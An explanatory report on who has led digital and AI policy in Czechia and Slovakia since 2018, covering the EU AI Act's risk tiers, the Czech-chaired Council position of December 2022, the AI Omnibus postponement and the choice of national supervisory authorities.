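# Who leads digital and AI policy in Czechia and Slovakia, and their part in the EU AI Act since 2018

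## What the AI Act asks of a member state, and who has held the digital brief since 2018

As members of the European Union, Czechia and Slovakia must both put the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, into effect. The Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. It applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments first having to copy it into domestic law, but national governments must still choose the public bodies that supervise AI on their territory and write the rules on penalties.

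Czechia keeps AI policy at its industry ministry and has picked a regulator outside the ministries, the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ), as its main supervisor under the AI Act. In Slovakia, the Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatization (MIRRI) writes AI policy. The Slovak draft law names the Office for Digital Integrity as the main supervisor, according to a June 2026 overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how member states carry out the Act. Czechia also helped shape the Act, as its deputy prime minister, Ivan Bartoš, chaired the December 2022 meeting where EU ministers agreed their position on the draft Act.

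### How the Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, most AI systems pose limited to no risk. Democracy Technologies gives video games and spam filters as examples of the lowest level, which the Act leaves almost entirely unregulated. The next level covers systems that could mislead people about what they are dealing with, such as chatbots and image generators. Their makers' main duty is disclosure, for instance by marking synthetic content.

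The AI Act's heavy duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, names several, including recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement, education and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. An Annex III system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that judgement before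 sale and register the system in an EU database.

The Act's highest risk tier covers practices it bans. Most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

General-purpose models, the large models on which other firms build their products, fall outside these risk tiers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over the makers of the most advanced ones on 2 August 2026.

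### How the Council arrives at a general approach

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amend and adopt them. Each government has one seat in the Council, and the minister responsible for the subject takes it.

The Council presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it chairs most of the Council's meetings. Its officials chair the working party in which national experts go through a draft article by article, its ambassadors chair the next round, and its minister chairs the final one. The chair has influence because it drafts the compromise texts and judges when a text is ready for ministers, but it gets no extra vote, and the other governments expect it to act as a neutral broker. Under the usual voting rule, a text needs the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per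 cent of the EU's population.

A general approach is the negotiating position that ministers agree on for a draft law. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* explains that it allows the Council to enter negotiations with the Parliament, known as trilogues, once the Parliament has its own position. It does not bind companies or public authorities.

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022 at a ministers' meeting that Bartoš chaired. European Sources Online lists the later steps. The Parliament settled its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 and reached an informal deal with the Council on 9 December that year. The Parliament endorsed the deal on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, some twenty months after the Council adopted its general approach.

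### The posts a government has to fill

The most powerful national body is the market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to it. A state may appoint several authorities and divide sectors among them, but one must serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states.

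The AI Omnibus expanded that contact role by giving the AI Office sole charge of more AI systems. These include many whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A Czech or Slovak authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the rules must now send the Office a reasoned request through its single point of contact, and the Office has up to four months to reply whether it will act. National authorities remain in charge of much else, including AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and systems that police forces, border agencies and banks themselves provide.

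The notifying authority has the narrower job of approving and monitoring the private or public bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. This outside assessment is required chiefly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need such a check. The authority does not normally examine the AI systems itself.

Article 77 covers public bodies that already enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and ombudsmen. They can obtain information that firms and authorities hold under the AI Act when they need it for their own work. Under the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), they now send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, get the material from the company. They keep any power that other laws give them to question a company directly.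 These bodies therefore depend more on their government's other appointments, since nobody can answer an Article 77 request in a country without a working market surveillance authority. Governments had to list their rights bodies by 2 November 2024. The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that all 27 had done so, with two bodies each for Czechia and Slovakia.

Finally, each state needs at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a firm can develop and test an AI system for a limited time before selling it. The firm and the authority agree on a plan in advance. If a test involves personal data, the data protection authority must take part. States may run a sandbox jointly, which could suit small neighbours like Czechia and Slovakia.

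### How much independence Article 70 requires

Most of the argument over who should supervise AI is about one sentence of the Act. In the current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 70*, market surveillance and notifying authorities "shall exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias" to safeguard the objectivity of their work. Their members must refrain from any action incompatible with their duties. The AI Omnibus left these requirements unchanged and, within Article 70, amended only the paragraph on giving guidance to companies.

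The sentence concerns how an authority uses its powers. It does not specify where in the state the authority must sit, who appoints its head, or whether a minister may give it instructions. Recital 153, part of the explanatory preamble, lets governments appoint "any kind of public entity" according to their own organisation and needs, in the version that the Future of Life Institute publishes. A ministry is a public entity, so the general rule does not exclude one, and a defender of a ministerial supervisor can fairly point to that.

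The requirement to act "impartially" supports critics of such an arrangement. A ministry that promotes the use of AI, funds AI projects or buys AI systems has an interest in the outcome of supervision, and its officials answer to a politician. A government could reduce the problem by protecting the supervisors from the minister's instructions, but Article 70 does not specify how, which seems only to postpone the dispute until the national law is written.

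Other countries have used the freedom to appoint both regulators and ministers. The Future of Life Institute's overview shows Cyprus and Lithuania giving the main role to communications regulators, while Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development both market surveillance authority and single point of contact. Ireland also began with a minister as the contact, though it planned to pass the role to a new National AI Office. These precedents show that governments consider a minister eligible, though a court might disagree.

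Supervisors of the most sensitive uses of AI must meet a stricter standard of independence. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, says they must be fully independent in biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum, border control and justice. On that reading, a ministry might supervise hiring software but would have a much weaker claim to supervise police facial recognition.

Article 70 also requires governments to give their national competent authorities adequate funding and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Governments must review those needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate.

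### The deadlines, before and after the AI Omnibus

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate their market surveillance and notifying authorities, and most missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) surveyed public documents a week before the deadline and found that 21 of the 27 member states had not yet submitted an implementing law. Czechia had at least published a plan by then, but the survey found no public information for Slovakia.

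Progress after that was slow. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, found that only three of the 19 countries it covered in April had national AI laws in force. The Future of Life Institute's count of 17 June 2026 covered all 27 member states. Nine had designated both kinds of authority and six had designated neither. The other twelve were in between, including Czechia and Slovakia, which each had a legislative proposal. The Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that fails to designate a market surveillance authority.

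The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier date, and pushed both back. The deadlines now stand as follows:

| Obligation | Date in the adopted text |
|---|---|
| Designation of national authorities | 2 August 2025 (unchanged) |
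| At least one national regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Accounts that still give August 2026 for high-risk systems describe the law before this amendment. For sandboxes, the version in the Official Journal of the European Union, which has legal force, gives 2 August 2027. The Council of the EU's online chronology gives 2 December 2027 instead.

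The preamble to the Omnibus gives two main reasons for the postponement: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. Governments that had missed their deadline for designating authorities therefore helped justify giving companies more time. The designation deadline itself did not change. The bans and most disclosure duties already apply, so a country without an authority has no national enforcer for them.

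High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Who held the digital and AI briefs

In Czechia the digital brief passed from a government commissioner for IT to a deputy prime minister and then, in October 2024, to another member of the cabinet. Andrej Babiš's government took over in December 2025. The Ministry of Industry and Trade has handled AI strategy separately, and was in charge of the revised national strategy of July 2024.

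Slovakia has kept the two briefs together, first in the office of the deputy prime minister for investments and informatisation and, since 2020, in the ministry that replaced it, MIRRI. TASR, the Slovak news agency, reported the latest handover, from Richard Raši to Samuel Migaľ. Migaľ's three stated priorities were sending EU funds directly to local governments, cybersecurity and applied research. AI was not among them, a sign of how broad the ministry's remit is.

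An asterisk marks names and dates that remain unconfirmed.

| Country | Period | Digital brief | AI brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 2018 to December 2021* | Vladimír Dzurilla*, government commissioner for IT | Ministry of Industry and Trade* |
| Czechia | December 2021* to autumn 2024 | Ivan Bartoš, deputy prime minister | Ministry of Industry and Trade |
| Czechia | October 2024 to December 2025 | Successor in the same government (name unconfirmed) | Ministry of Industry and Trade* |
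| Czechia | From December 2025 | Babiš government (name unconfirmed) | Ministry of Industry and Trade* |
| Slovakia | March 2018 to March 2020* | Richard Raši*, deputy prime minister for investments and informatisation | Same office* |
| Slovakia | March 2020 to May 2023* | Veronika Remišová*, at MIRRI from its creation in 2020 | MIRRI |
| Slovakia | May to October 2023* | Peter Balík*, MIRRI | MIRRI |
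| Slovakia | October 2023* to March 2025 | Richard Raši, MIRRI | MIRRI |
| Slovakia | From 19 March 2025 | Samuel Migaľ, MIRRI (still in office in December 2026*) | MIRRI |

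## Ivan Bartoš and the Council's position of December 2022

Ivan Bartoš chaired the ministers' meeting of 6 December 2022 as Czechia's deputy prime minister for digitalisation and minister for regional development. He co-founded the Czech Pirate Party in 2009 and led it for many years. According to the Czech government's official biography, *Ivan Bartoš*, he entered parliament in autumn 2017, chaired its committee on public administration and regional development for four years, and kept his seat in 2021.

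His two statements on the AI Act were short, and both came with the December agreement. In the Council of the EU's press release, he called AI "of paramount importance for our future" and said ministers had struck a "delicate balance" between wider use of the technology and citizens' fundamental rights. In a Euractiv report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he added that the final text took account of "the key concerns of the member states". He was speaking as the chair of a negotiation, so both remarks are weak evidence of his personal views on AI.

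Bartoš lost office because a new digital system for issuing building permits had run into trouble. On 24 September 2024 Prime Minister Petr Fiala told Czech media that Bartoš was "not managerially capable" of completing it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Czech government in crisis after premier sacks coalition partner's leader*. None of Fiala's reported reasons concerned AI. Fiala wanted to keep the coalition together, and Radio Prague International's *PM announces decision to dismiss Deputy Prime Minister Ivan Bartoš* reports that he praised the other two Pirate ministers and asked the party for a new candidate. But the Pirates had just fallen from 99 regional deputies to three, and they chose to leave. Bartoš's term ended on 30 September and the party left the next day, after 79 per cent backed the move in an online vote of members, according to *Czech Republic* (2024), an analysis by the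 Warsaw research institute OSW.

### The Czech drafts, July to November 2022

The Czech presidency built on a first, partial compromise that Slovenia drafted in 2021 and a complete one that France presented on 17 June 2022, two weeks before Czechia took the chair. Several changes in the December text date from the Slovenian draft, which extended the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to cover those in a weak social or economic position and added digital infrastructure to the high-risk list (Council of the EU, 2021).

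The Czech presidency began by asking national experts to discuss four unresolved issues on 5 July. The Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022) set out these issues and named the December ministers' meeting as the target for a general approach. The presidency then based its drafts on the options with the widest support in that debate, according to the Council's note to the third compromise text.

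The first Czech draft, officially the second compromise, went to the experts on 20 July. It refocused the definition of AI on machine learning and knowledge-based techniques, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk* reported that the draft also removed biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features, from the high-risk list.

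The September draft dealt with general-purpose AI systems. Its main change, according to Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022), was that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to these systems directly. The Commission would first have to adopt implementing acts, which are detailed secondary rules, specifying how the requirements should apply. The experts discussed a further draft on 25 October and 8 November. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council clarifies certain concepts, competences and exemptions* notes that this draft restored the word "remote" to "remote biometric identification". The word helps to distinguish cameras that scan a crowd from a fingerprint reader that checks one person at a door.

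On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the final version to ministers without changes. The history in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) suggests that Bartoš's own role was fairly modest. Officials had drafted the wording, national experts had argued over it, and ambassadors had settled it more than two weeks before he opened the meeting at which ministers unanimously supported it. There is no sign that he personally wrote or changed a provision. He can take credit for chairing that meeting, for defending the result in public, and, as the responsible minister, for a presidency that met its own deadline.

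### What the Council changed in the Commission's proposal

All these drafts started from the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). The law firm Wilson Sonsini judged the Council's version "more business-friendly" overall. That seems right for the duties on companies, though the Council also widened some of the bans.

The Commission had defined AI as software built with any technique on a list. The list covered machine learning and logic-based systems, but also statistical approaches and search and optimisation methods, which much ordinary software uses. The Council deleted the list, along with the Commission's power to extend it. Under the new definition, an AI system operates with "elements of autonomy" and infers how to reach a set of objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The preamble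 excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. The changes narrowed the definition only partly, because the same preamble gives logistic regression and Bayesian estimation, two standard statistical methods, as examples of machine learning.

The Commission wanted to ban public authorities from social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. The Council extended the ban to private companies.

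Under the 2021 proposal, any system with a use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. The Council exempted listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision in question and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission would have had a year after the law's entry into force to specify when output met that test. The Council also removed crime analytics, deepfake detection by police and checks on the authenticity of travel documents from the list, and added critical digital infrastructure and the pricing of life and health insurance.

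The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. The Council's text would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, but only after the Commission adopted implementing acts, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Providers could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith, and small and medium-sized firms were mostly exempt. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the ministers met, so governments agreed on these rules before they could see how quickly such systems would spread.

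The Council excluded military, defence and national security uses of AI from the Act, whether a public body or a private contractor carried out the work. The Commission had excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The reason given in the preamble is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone. A system built for an intelligence service would come under the Act if the police later used it for ordinary law enforcement, and a police system would fall outside the Act whenever a security service used it for national security.

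**Law enforcement.** The Commission's proposal and the Council's position both banned police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, except for certain purposes. The Council widened these exceptions. The Commission would have allowed such use against an "imminent" threat to life or safety. The Council dropped the word "imminent" and added threats to health and critical infrastructure. It also let police use the systems to search for suspects in further offences, if these carried a maximum sentence of at least five years in prison under national law. A judge or an independent authority still had to approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases.

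Several smaller changes also loosened the rules for police, border and asylum authorities. These authorities would not have to register their high-risk systems in the public EU database, and governments could exempt them from a rule that two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. In an emergency, police could start using a high-risk system before seeking authorisation.

The Commission had planned to chair the new European AI Board. The Council gave the chair to a member state and let the Commission attend without a vote. It also dropped a requirement for each country to name one national supervisory authority, and added the phrase "any kind of public entity" to the preamble. People who defend having a ministry as supervisor can now rely on that phrase.

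The Council kept the maximum fine at €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but reserved it for breaches of the bans. It capped the fine for smaller firms at 3 per cent of turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 million would have faced a maximum of €30 million under the 2021 proposal and €300,000 under the Council's text.

### A CV-screening tool under three texts

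Recruitment has been on the high-risk list since 2021, so a hiring tool illustrates what the changes meant in practice. Suppose 400 people apply for one accounting job. The employer buys software trained on past hiring decisions that scores every applicant, and a recruiter reads only the 30 CVs with the highest scores.

Under the 2021 proposal, the tool counts as AI because it uses machine learning, and as high-risk because its purpose is to filter job applications. It is high-risk no matter how much the recruiter relies on its score.

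The 2022 text adds a third step, which is to determine whether the output is purely accessory to the decision. Here it clearly is not, because 370 people are eliminated before anyone has read their applications, so the tool remains high-risk.

But if the recruiter reads all 400 CVs and treats the score only as a second opinion, the vendor could argue that the score is accessory. The preamble to the Council's text weakens that argument, because it says that profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, should not typically count as accessory. The word "typically" allows exceptions, though, and the vendor would have had to wait for the Commission's rules to be sure.

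The final law of 2024 closes that gap. Article 6 exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, and describes four such situations: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling, so the second-opinion tool is high-risk too.

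The texts differ most on simpler tools:

| What the tool does | 2021 proposal | Council text of 2022 | Law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects applicants who lack a required certificate, using a rule the employer wrote | Arguably AI, and then high-risk | Not AI | Not AI |
| Uses a trained model to convert CVs to a standard layout | Probably high-risk | Probably exempt as accessory | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task |
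| Scores applicants, but the recruiter reads every CV | High-risk | Probably high-risk, but open to dispute | High-risk |
| Scores applicants and decides whose CV the recruiter reads | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

For the two scoring tools, the Council's extra layer would have created some doubt but changed little else. It mainly spared makers of clerical software from duties designed for systems used to judge people. Council of the EU papers with one delegation's comments suggest that governments also argued about whether listed systems should be high-risk by default. An earlier wording seems to have counted a listed system as high-risk only if its output was more than accessory. The December version made a listed system high-risk unless an exception applied.

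### The case for a "delicate balance"

Bartoš argued his case only briefly, but the text he defended supports a reasonable argument that treating software that formats CVs like software that scores them wastes companies' and regulators' effort. It also makes the rules harder to defend where they matter. The Council removed some of these unnecessary requirements and added protections that the Commission had not proposed. It widened the bans, gave people an explicit right to complain to a market surveillance authority, and required many public bodies to register the high-risk systems they used.

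On security, a defender of the Council's position could say that it recognised an existing limit, since the treaties reserve national security for the member states. The rules on live facial recognition also limited what governments could allow, without requiring them to allow any of it. Police could use the exceptions only where national law expressly permitted it, so a country that disliked the technology could keep its police from using it in public at all.

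There is also a political argument that the Council needed a position before it could negotiate with the Parliament, and that a draft interior ministries rejected might have held up the whole law. The Czech presidency got all 27 governments to agree in under six months.

BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, also objected. It said that the high-risk categories were still too wide, that leaving details to later implementing acts would create uncertainty for investors, and that regulating general-purpose AI broadly went against the Act's focus on risky uses. Criticism from both sides is weak evidence that the position was balanced, because the companies were objecting to costs and uncertainty, while the rights objections concerned what the state may do to people who cannot opt out.

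### Facial recognition and the Pirates

Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted within weeks of the proposal's publication that some organisations disapproved of its exceptions for public security. The Council then widened those exceptions. Lewis Silkin's *The EU agrees that artificial intelligence should be closely regulated* (2023), a law firm's commentary, asked whether the national security exclusion might let states carry out surveillance that infringes citizens' freedoms, and how anyone would monitor that.

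This question is hard to answer under the Council's text because the exclusion depends on the purpose for which an authority uses a system, and the authority is usually the first to describe that purpose. If a security service says it is scanning a demonstration for national security, the Act's safeguards do not apply, and a market surveillance authority has no obvious way to test the claim. National courts and parliamentary committees may be able to, but the strength of their oversight varies by country.

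The ban also covered only live identification by or for the police. Running recorded footage through a face database a day later was a high-risk use, so it was legal if the system met the requirements. The difference may not matter much to somebody who attended a protest. Because police systems stayed out of the public database, journalists and campaigners would have had trouble finding out which ones were in use.

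The Czech digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium has campaigned against biometric mass surveillance as part of Reclaim Your Face, a European coalition that wants it banned. Pirate members of the European Parliament have also argued against facial recognition in public places. This puts Bartoš, the party's leader, in an awkward position because he presented wider police exceptions as part of a good balance.

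In Bartoš's defence, a Council chair acts as a neutral broker and does not write his party's programme into the text, and the text left Czechia free not to allow any live facial recognition. The first point has some merit, but it is hard to attribute the exceptions to other governments while taking credit for the balance that includes them. The freedom in the second point would protect people in Czechia only if the Czech parliament chose to use it, and would not protect people in countries that allowed the technology. Neither of Bartoš's two statements mentions facial recognition, and it is unconfirmed whether he replied to such criticism elsewhere.

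### What reached the 2024 law

Negotiators kept the Council's idea of an exit from the high-risk list but dropped its "purely accessory" test. In September 2023 Spain, which then held the presidency, asked the ambassadors for a revised negotiating mandate. The new test combined elements of the Council's and the Parliament's approaches (Council of the EU, 2023). The result was the list of four situations and the absolute rule on profiling. Vendors can now apply the test themselves without waiting for an implementing act.

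The definition also changed again. The final wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, covers any "machine-based system" that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. It names no techniques. The Council's distinction between inference and rules written by people remains in the preamble.

The Council had planned to leave the rules for general-purpose AI to secondary legislation, but negotiators discarded that plan almost entirely. ChatGPT had been public for a year by then, and a promise of later rules was no longer enough. The 2024 law instead places duties directly on the companies that make the underlying models, including technical documentation and a copyright policy, with further duties for the most powerful models.

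The Council kept much of what it wanted on security. The law keeps the national security exclusion but adds that the use must be "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Police may still start using a high-risk system in an emergency before they have authorisation, and governments may still waive the two-person check. But the exceptions for live facial recognition are narrower than in the Council's text. A threat to life must again be imminent, the list no longer includes critical infrastructure, and police may search for suspects only for a fixed list of serious offences and must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. Police and border authorities must now register their high-risk systems, though in a part of the database closed to the public. The law also bans some practices that the Council had left legal, such as emotion recognition at work and in schools,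 and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet.

The wider bans on social scoring and on exploiting vulnerable people survived, as did the right to complain and the AI Board led by member states. The maximum fine, however, rose to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, and smaller firms pay at most the lower of the two amounts. For the company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is €700,000, more than twice the Council's figure.

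The Council had also wanted to give companies 36 months to prepare, but the 2024 law gave most of them 24. Czechia later joined the calls for a postponement. Under the AI Omnibus, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from December 2027, four months later than under the Council's 36-month timetable.

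## Czechia: AI strategy, the push for later deadlines and a telecoms regulator as supervisor

Ivan Bartoš handled the AI Act in Brussels as minister for digitalisation, but the Ministry of Industry and Trade was responsible for AI strategy at home. The ministry later took charge of implementing the Act and wrote the bill that would make the telecoms regulator, ČTÚ, the main supervisor. The cabinet approved the bill on 9 November 2026, fifteen months after the EU deadline for designating authorities, and parliament still had to pass it.

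### Two strategies from the industry ministry

In early 2019 the government told the industry minister to write a national AI strategy. The ministry's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice* (2019) set three aims. Czechia was to become a European and world leader in AI research, in fields such as cybersecurity, advanced manufacturing and robotics. Czech firms were to use that research to move into more productive work, and all of society was to share in the gains, without discrimination. The more concrete targets included a European centre of excellence by 2021 and the first 40 graduates of an English-language doctoral programme in AI by 2027.

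The strategy treated AI mainly as a matter of economic growth, which probably explains why the industry ministry got responsibility for it. It called the economy the driving force of the AI transformation and was itself part of the "digital economy and society" section of the government's wider digital programme. There was also no digital ministry at the time, and a government commissioner for IT held the digital brief. The industry ministry kept AI after Bartoš became deputy prime minister for digitalisation.

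The ministry coordinates the work but shares it with other bodies. Under the 2019 strategy, each chapter had its own responsible body, and a Committee for AI brought them together. A deputy industry minister chaired the committee, and its members included deputy ministers from four other departments, a vice-president of the Confederation of Industry and the head of the main trade union confederation.

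At the end of 2022, the ministry counted 49 of the first strategy's goals as met, 93 as under way and 35 as not carried out, according to Vláda ČR's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030*, which replaced that strategy in 2024. Only 39 of the 90 goals due by 2021 had been met. The best results were in education and the labour market, and the most failures were in law and ethics. This might suggest that an industry ministry puts such matters last, although other bodies shared responsibility for them.

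The 2024 strategy runs to 2030 and covers seven areas: research, education, skills and the labour market, ethics and law, security, business, and public administration. Jozef Síkela, then industry minister, wrote in his preface that the strategy most emphasised putting research to practical use. One of the strategy's legal goals is to build enough expertise to supervise AI and enforce the rules. The industry ministry remained the main coordinator.

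Neither strategy has a confirmed total budget. The 2019 strategy arranged its goals around the EU's budget periods so that Czechia could draw on the EU programmes Digital Europe and Horizon Europe. The 2024 strategy leaves funding sources for individual projects to a separate action plan.

AI adoption still seems to be a weak point. In a March 2026 presentation, *AI jako priorita vlády*, the government's AI commissioner, Lukáš Kačena, listed weak adoption by companies and the state among the country's problems, along with poor support for research and the loss of talent abroad. He gave no percentage, and the latest share of Czech firms using AI and how it compares with the EU average are unconfirmed.

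### The AI commissioner and the prime minister's council

Jan Kavalírek was government commissioner for AI under Petr Fiala's government, and Kačena took over in January 2026, a month after Andrej Babiš's government took office. Kačena described the job as coordinating AI policy across government. It includes the strategy, legislation, adoption by firms and the state, support for research, international cooperation and public communication. The commissioner must rely on ministers to carry out most of this work.

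On 9 November 2026 the cabinet set up the Government Council for AI, which gives the commissioner a more direct route to the prime minister, who chairs it. The council is to coordinate the national strategy and prepare major decisions for the government, Brejlová reported in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*. Kačena said members can take proposals to him, selected ministers or the prime minister "without intermediaries". He said the idea came partly from a meeting with Singapore's ambassador, who had praised Singapore's AI council.

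The members include Michal Pěchouček, rector of the Czech Technical University; Jan Hajič, who leads the European language-model project OpenEuroLLM; and Ondřej Vlček, founder of the company Aisle. They are unpaid, and the industry ministry runs the council within its existing budget. Brejlová describes the rest as figures from universities and business. None of the people she names represents employees or a civil rights group, whereas the 2019 committee at least had a seat for the unions. This matters more for advice on AI in public administration than on start-ups, because the people affected by public administration often cannot choose another provider.

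Fiala's opposition party, ODS (2026), said in an April resolution of its shadow cabinet that the government talked about AI but lacked quick, concrete and measurable steps. It also wanted Czechia to implement the AI Act in a minimal form, which the government does not oppose. The law firm CMS, in *AI laws and regulation in Czech Republic*, describes the government's draft as "only a minimum implementation".

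### Kavalírek's case for postponement

On 6 June 2025 Kavalírek presented the Council of the EU with a proposal to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were then due to apply in August 2026. Sedlák reports in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence* that he gradually won over other member states. Kavalírek argued that companies would risk penalties for failing to meet requirements when the necessary infrastructure did not exist and nobody was ready.

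The most important thing missing was technical standards. The AI Act requires the maker of a hiring tool, for example, to control the quality of its training data, but leaves it to standards to specify which tests are good enough. A company that starts without them has to guess, and may have to repeat the work once they come out. The Confederation of Industry (Svaz průmyslu a dopravy ČR) called this costly implementation "blind" in *Digitální omnibus* (2025). In a separate position paper, it also complained that the EU's AI Office had too few staff and that officials had shut business out of many of the preparations.

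These are good reasons not to penalise companies for guessing wrong. They support a delay until the standards are ready and firms have had time to apply them, but they do not by themselves show how long the delay should be.

Czechia proposed a delay before the European Commission did, but the standards were late whatever Czechia did, and the Commission had its own reason to act. Kavalírek said that all of Europe had gained time "thanks to our initiative", and Sedlák wrote that the postponement was largely the work of Czechia. The timing fits their account, because the Commission presented its proposal on 19 November 2025, more than five months after the Czech one. But epravo.cz's *Digital Omnibus o AI* (2026) notes that the Commission had spent months consulting businesses, the public and member states.

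The Confederation of Industry (Svaz průmyslu a dopravy ČR) credits the changes to both Czech officials and its own lobbying. In November 2025 it said the Commission had granted a fundamental Czech demand by tying the high-risk duties to the publication of standards. It also claimed success in removing the duty to register systems exempt from the high-risk category. The final AI Omnibus instead sets fixed dates for the high-risk duties, December 2027 and August 2028, and still requires providers to register exempt systems.

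*Evropský akt o umělé inteligenci a Česká republika*, an undated overview on i-star.cz, says Czechia had earlier proposed a two-year delay for some duties and the other states refused. If that is right, something other than Czech persuasion changed in the meantime, and the missing standards are the obvious candidate. Other governments' 2025 proposals are unconfirmed, so nobody can fairly rank Czechia's contribution against theirs. Kavalírek seems to have been an early and active advocate, but "largely" is harder to defend, since the change needed a Commission proposal, a majority in the Council and a vote in the European Parliament, which came on 16 June 2026.

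Kavalírek also has an interest in how people remember the campaign. He has since become an "AI ambassador" for central and eastern Europe, a role that Lupa.cz, Sedlák's news site, treats as a return to lobbying. He also works for České Radiokomunikace, which hopes to bring a large EU-backed AI computing centre to Czechia.

The Babiš government kept the policy. In February 2026 the Czech Senate, the upper house of parliament, agreed with the government's support for postponement but added a reservation (*363rd Resolution of the Senate*, 2026).

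The delay mainly harms people whom these systems assess. Someone who applies for a job or a loan in 2027 will not have the safeguards originally due from August 2026. Part of that loss could last, because the exemption for systems already on the market gives vendors a reason to sell early and update cautiously. The delay is also unfair to companies that spent money to be ready on time.

Czechia's own record weakens its argument further. Missing standards were outside its control, but a missing Czech law was not.

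### How the telecoms office got the job

The cabinet chose the supervisors on 28 May 2025, nine days before Kavalírek asked the Council for more time. Under government resolution 394, the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) was to become one of the market surveillance authorities and start preparing, according to its annual report for 2025. The same plan assigned the industry ministry to draft a law and named the standards office, ÚNMZ, as notifying authority, as ÚNMZ's *Vláda schválila klíčový dokument pro rozvoj i bezpečnost AI v Česku* (2025) explains.

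ČTÚ is an independent regulator for telecommunications and post, with a five-member council and six regional offices. The government had already chosen it in 2023 to coordinate supervision under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Fiala's government argued that this experience with digital markets made it suitable for AI. The choice also means that officials who check AI systems do not report to the industry minister, whose ministry promotes AI in industry. The separation is incomplete because the government appoints ČTÚ's chair and council members.

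While in opposition, Karel Havlíček doubted that ČTÚ had the capacity and suggested that the industry ministry do the job instead, according to i-star.cz. He is now the industry minister, and the bill he took to the cabinet gives ČTÚ the main role. His reasons for changing course are unconfirmed. His doubt was reasonable, because expertise in radio frequencies and postal services is not much help in judging whether a hiring tool discriminates.

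The consultation on the draft law ended in October 2025. In *Připomínky Svazu průmyslu a dopravy České republiky k Návrhu zákona* (2025), the Confederation of Industry asked for 30 days instead of 15 to report changes in the facts on which a supervisor had based certain decisions. It also noted that the draft did not specify which authority would handle several of the offences it created.

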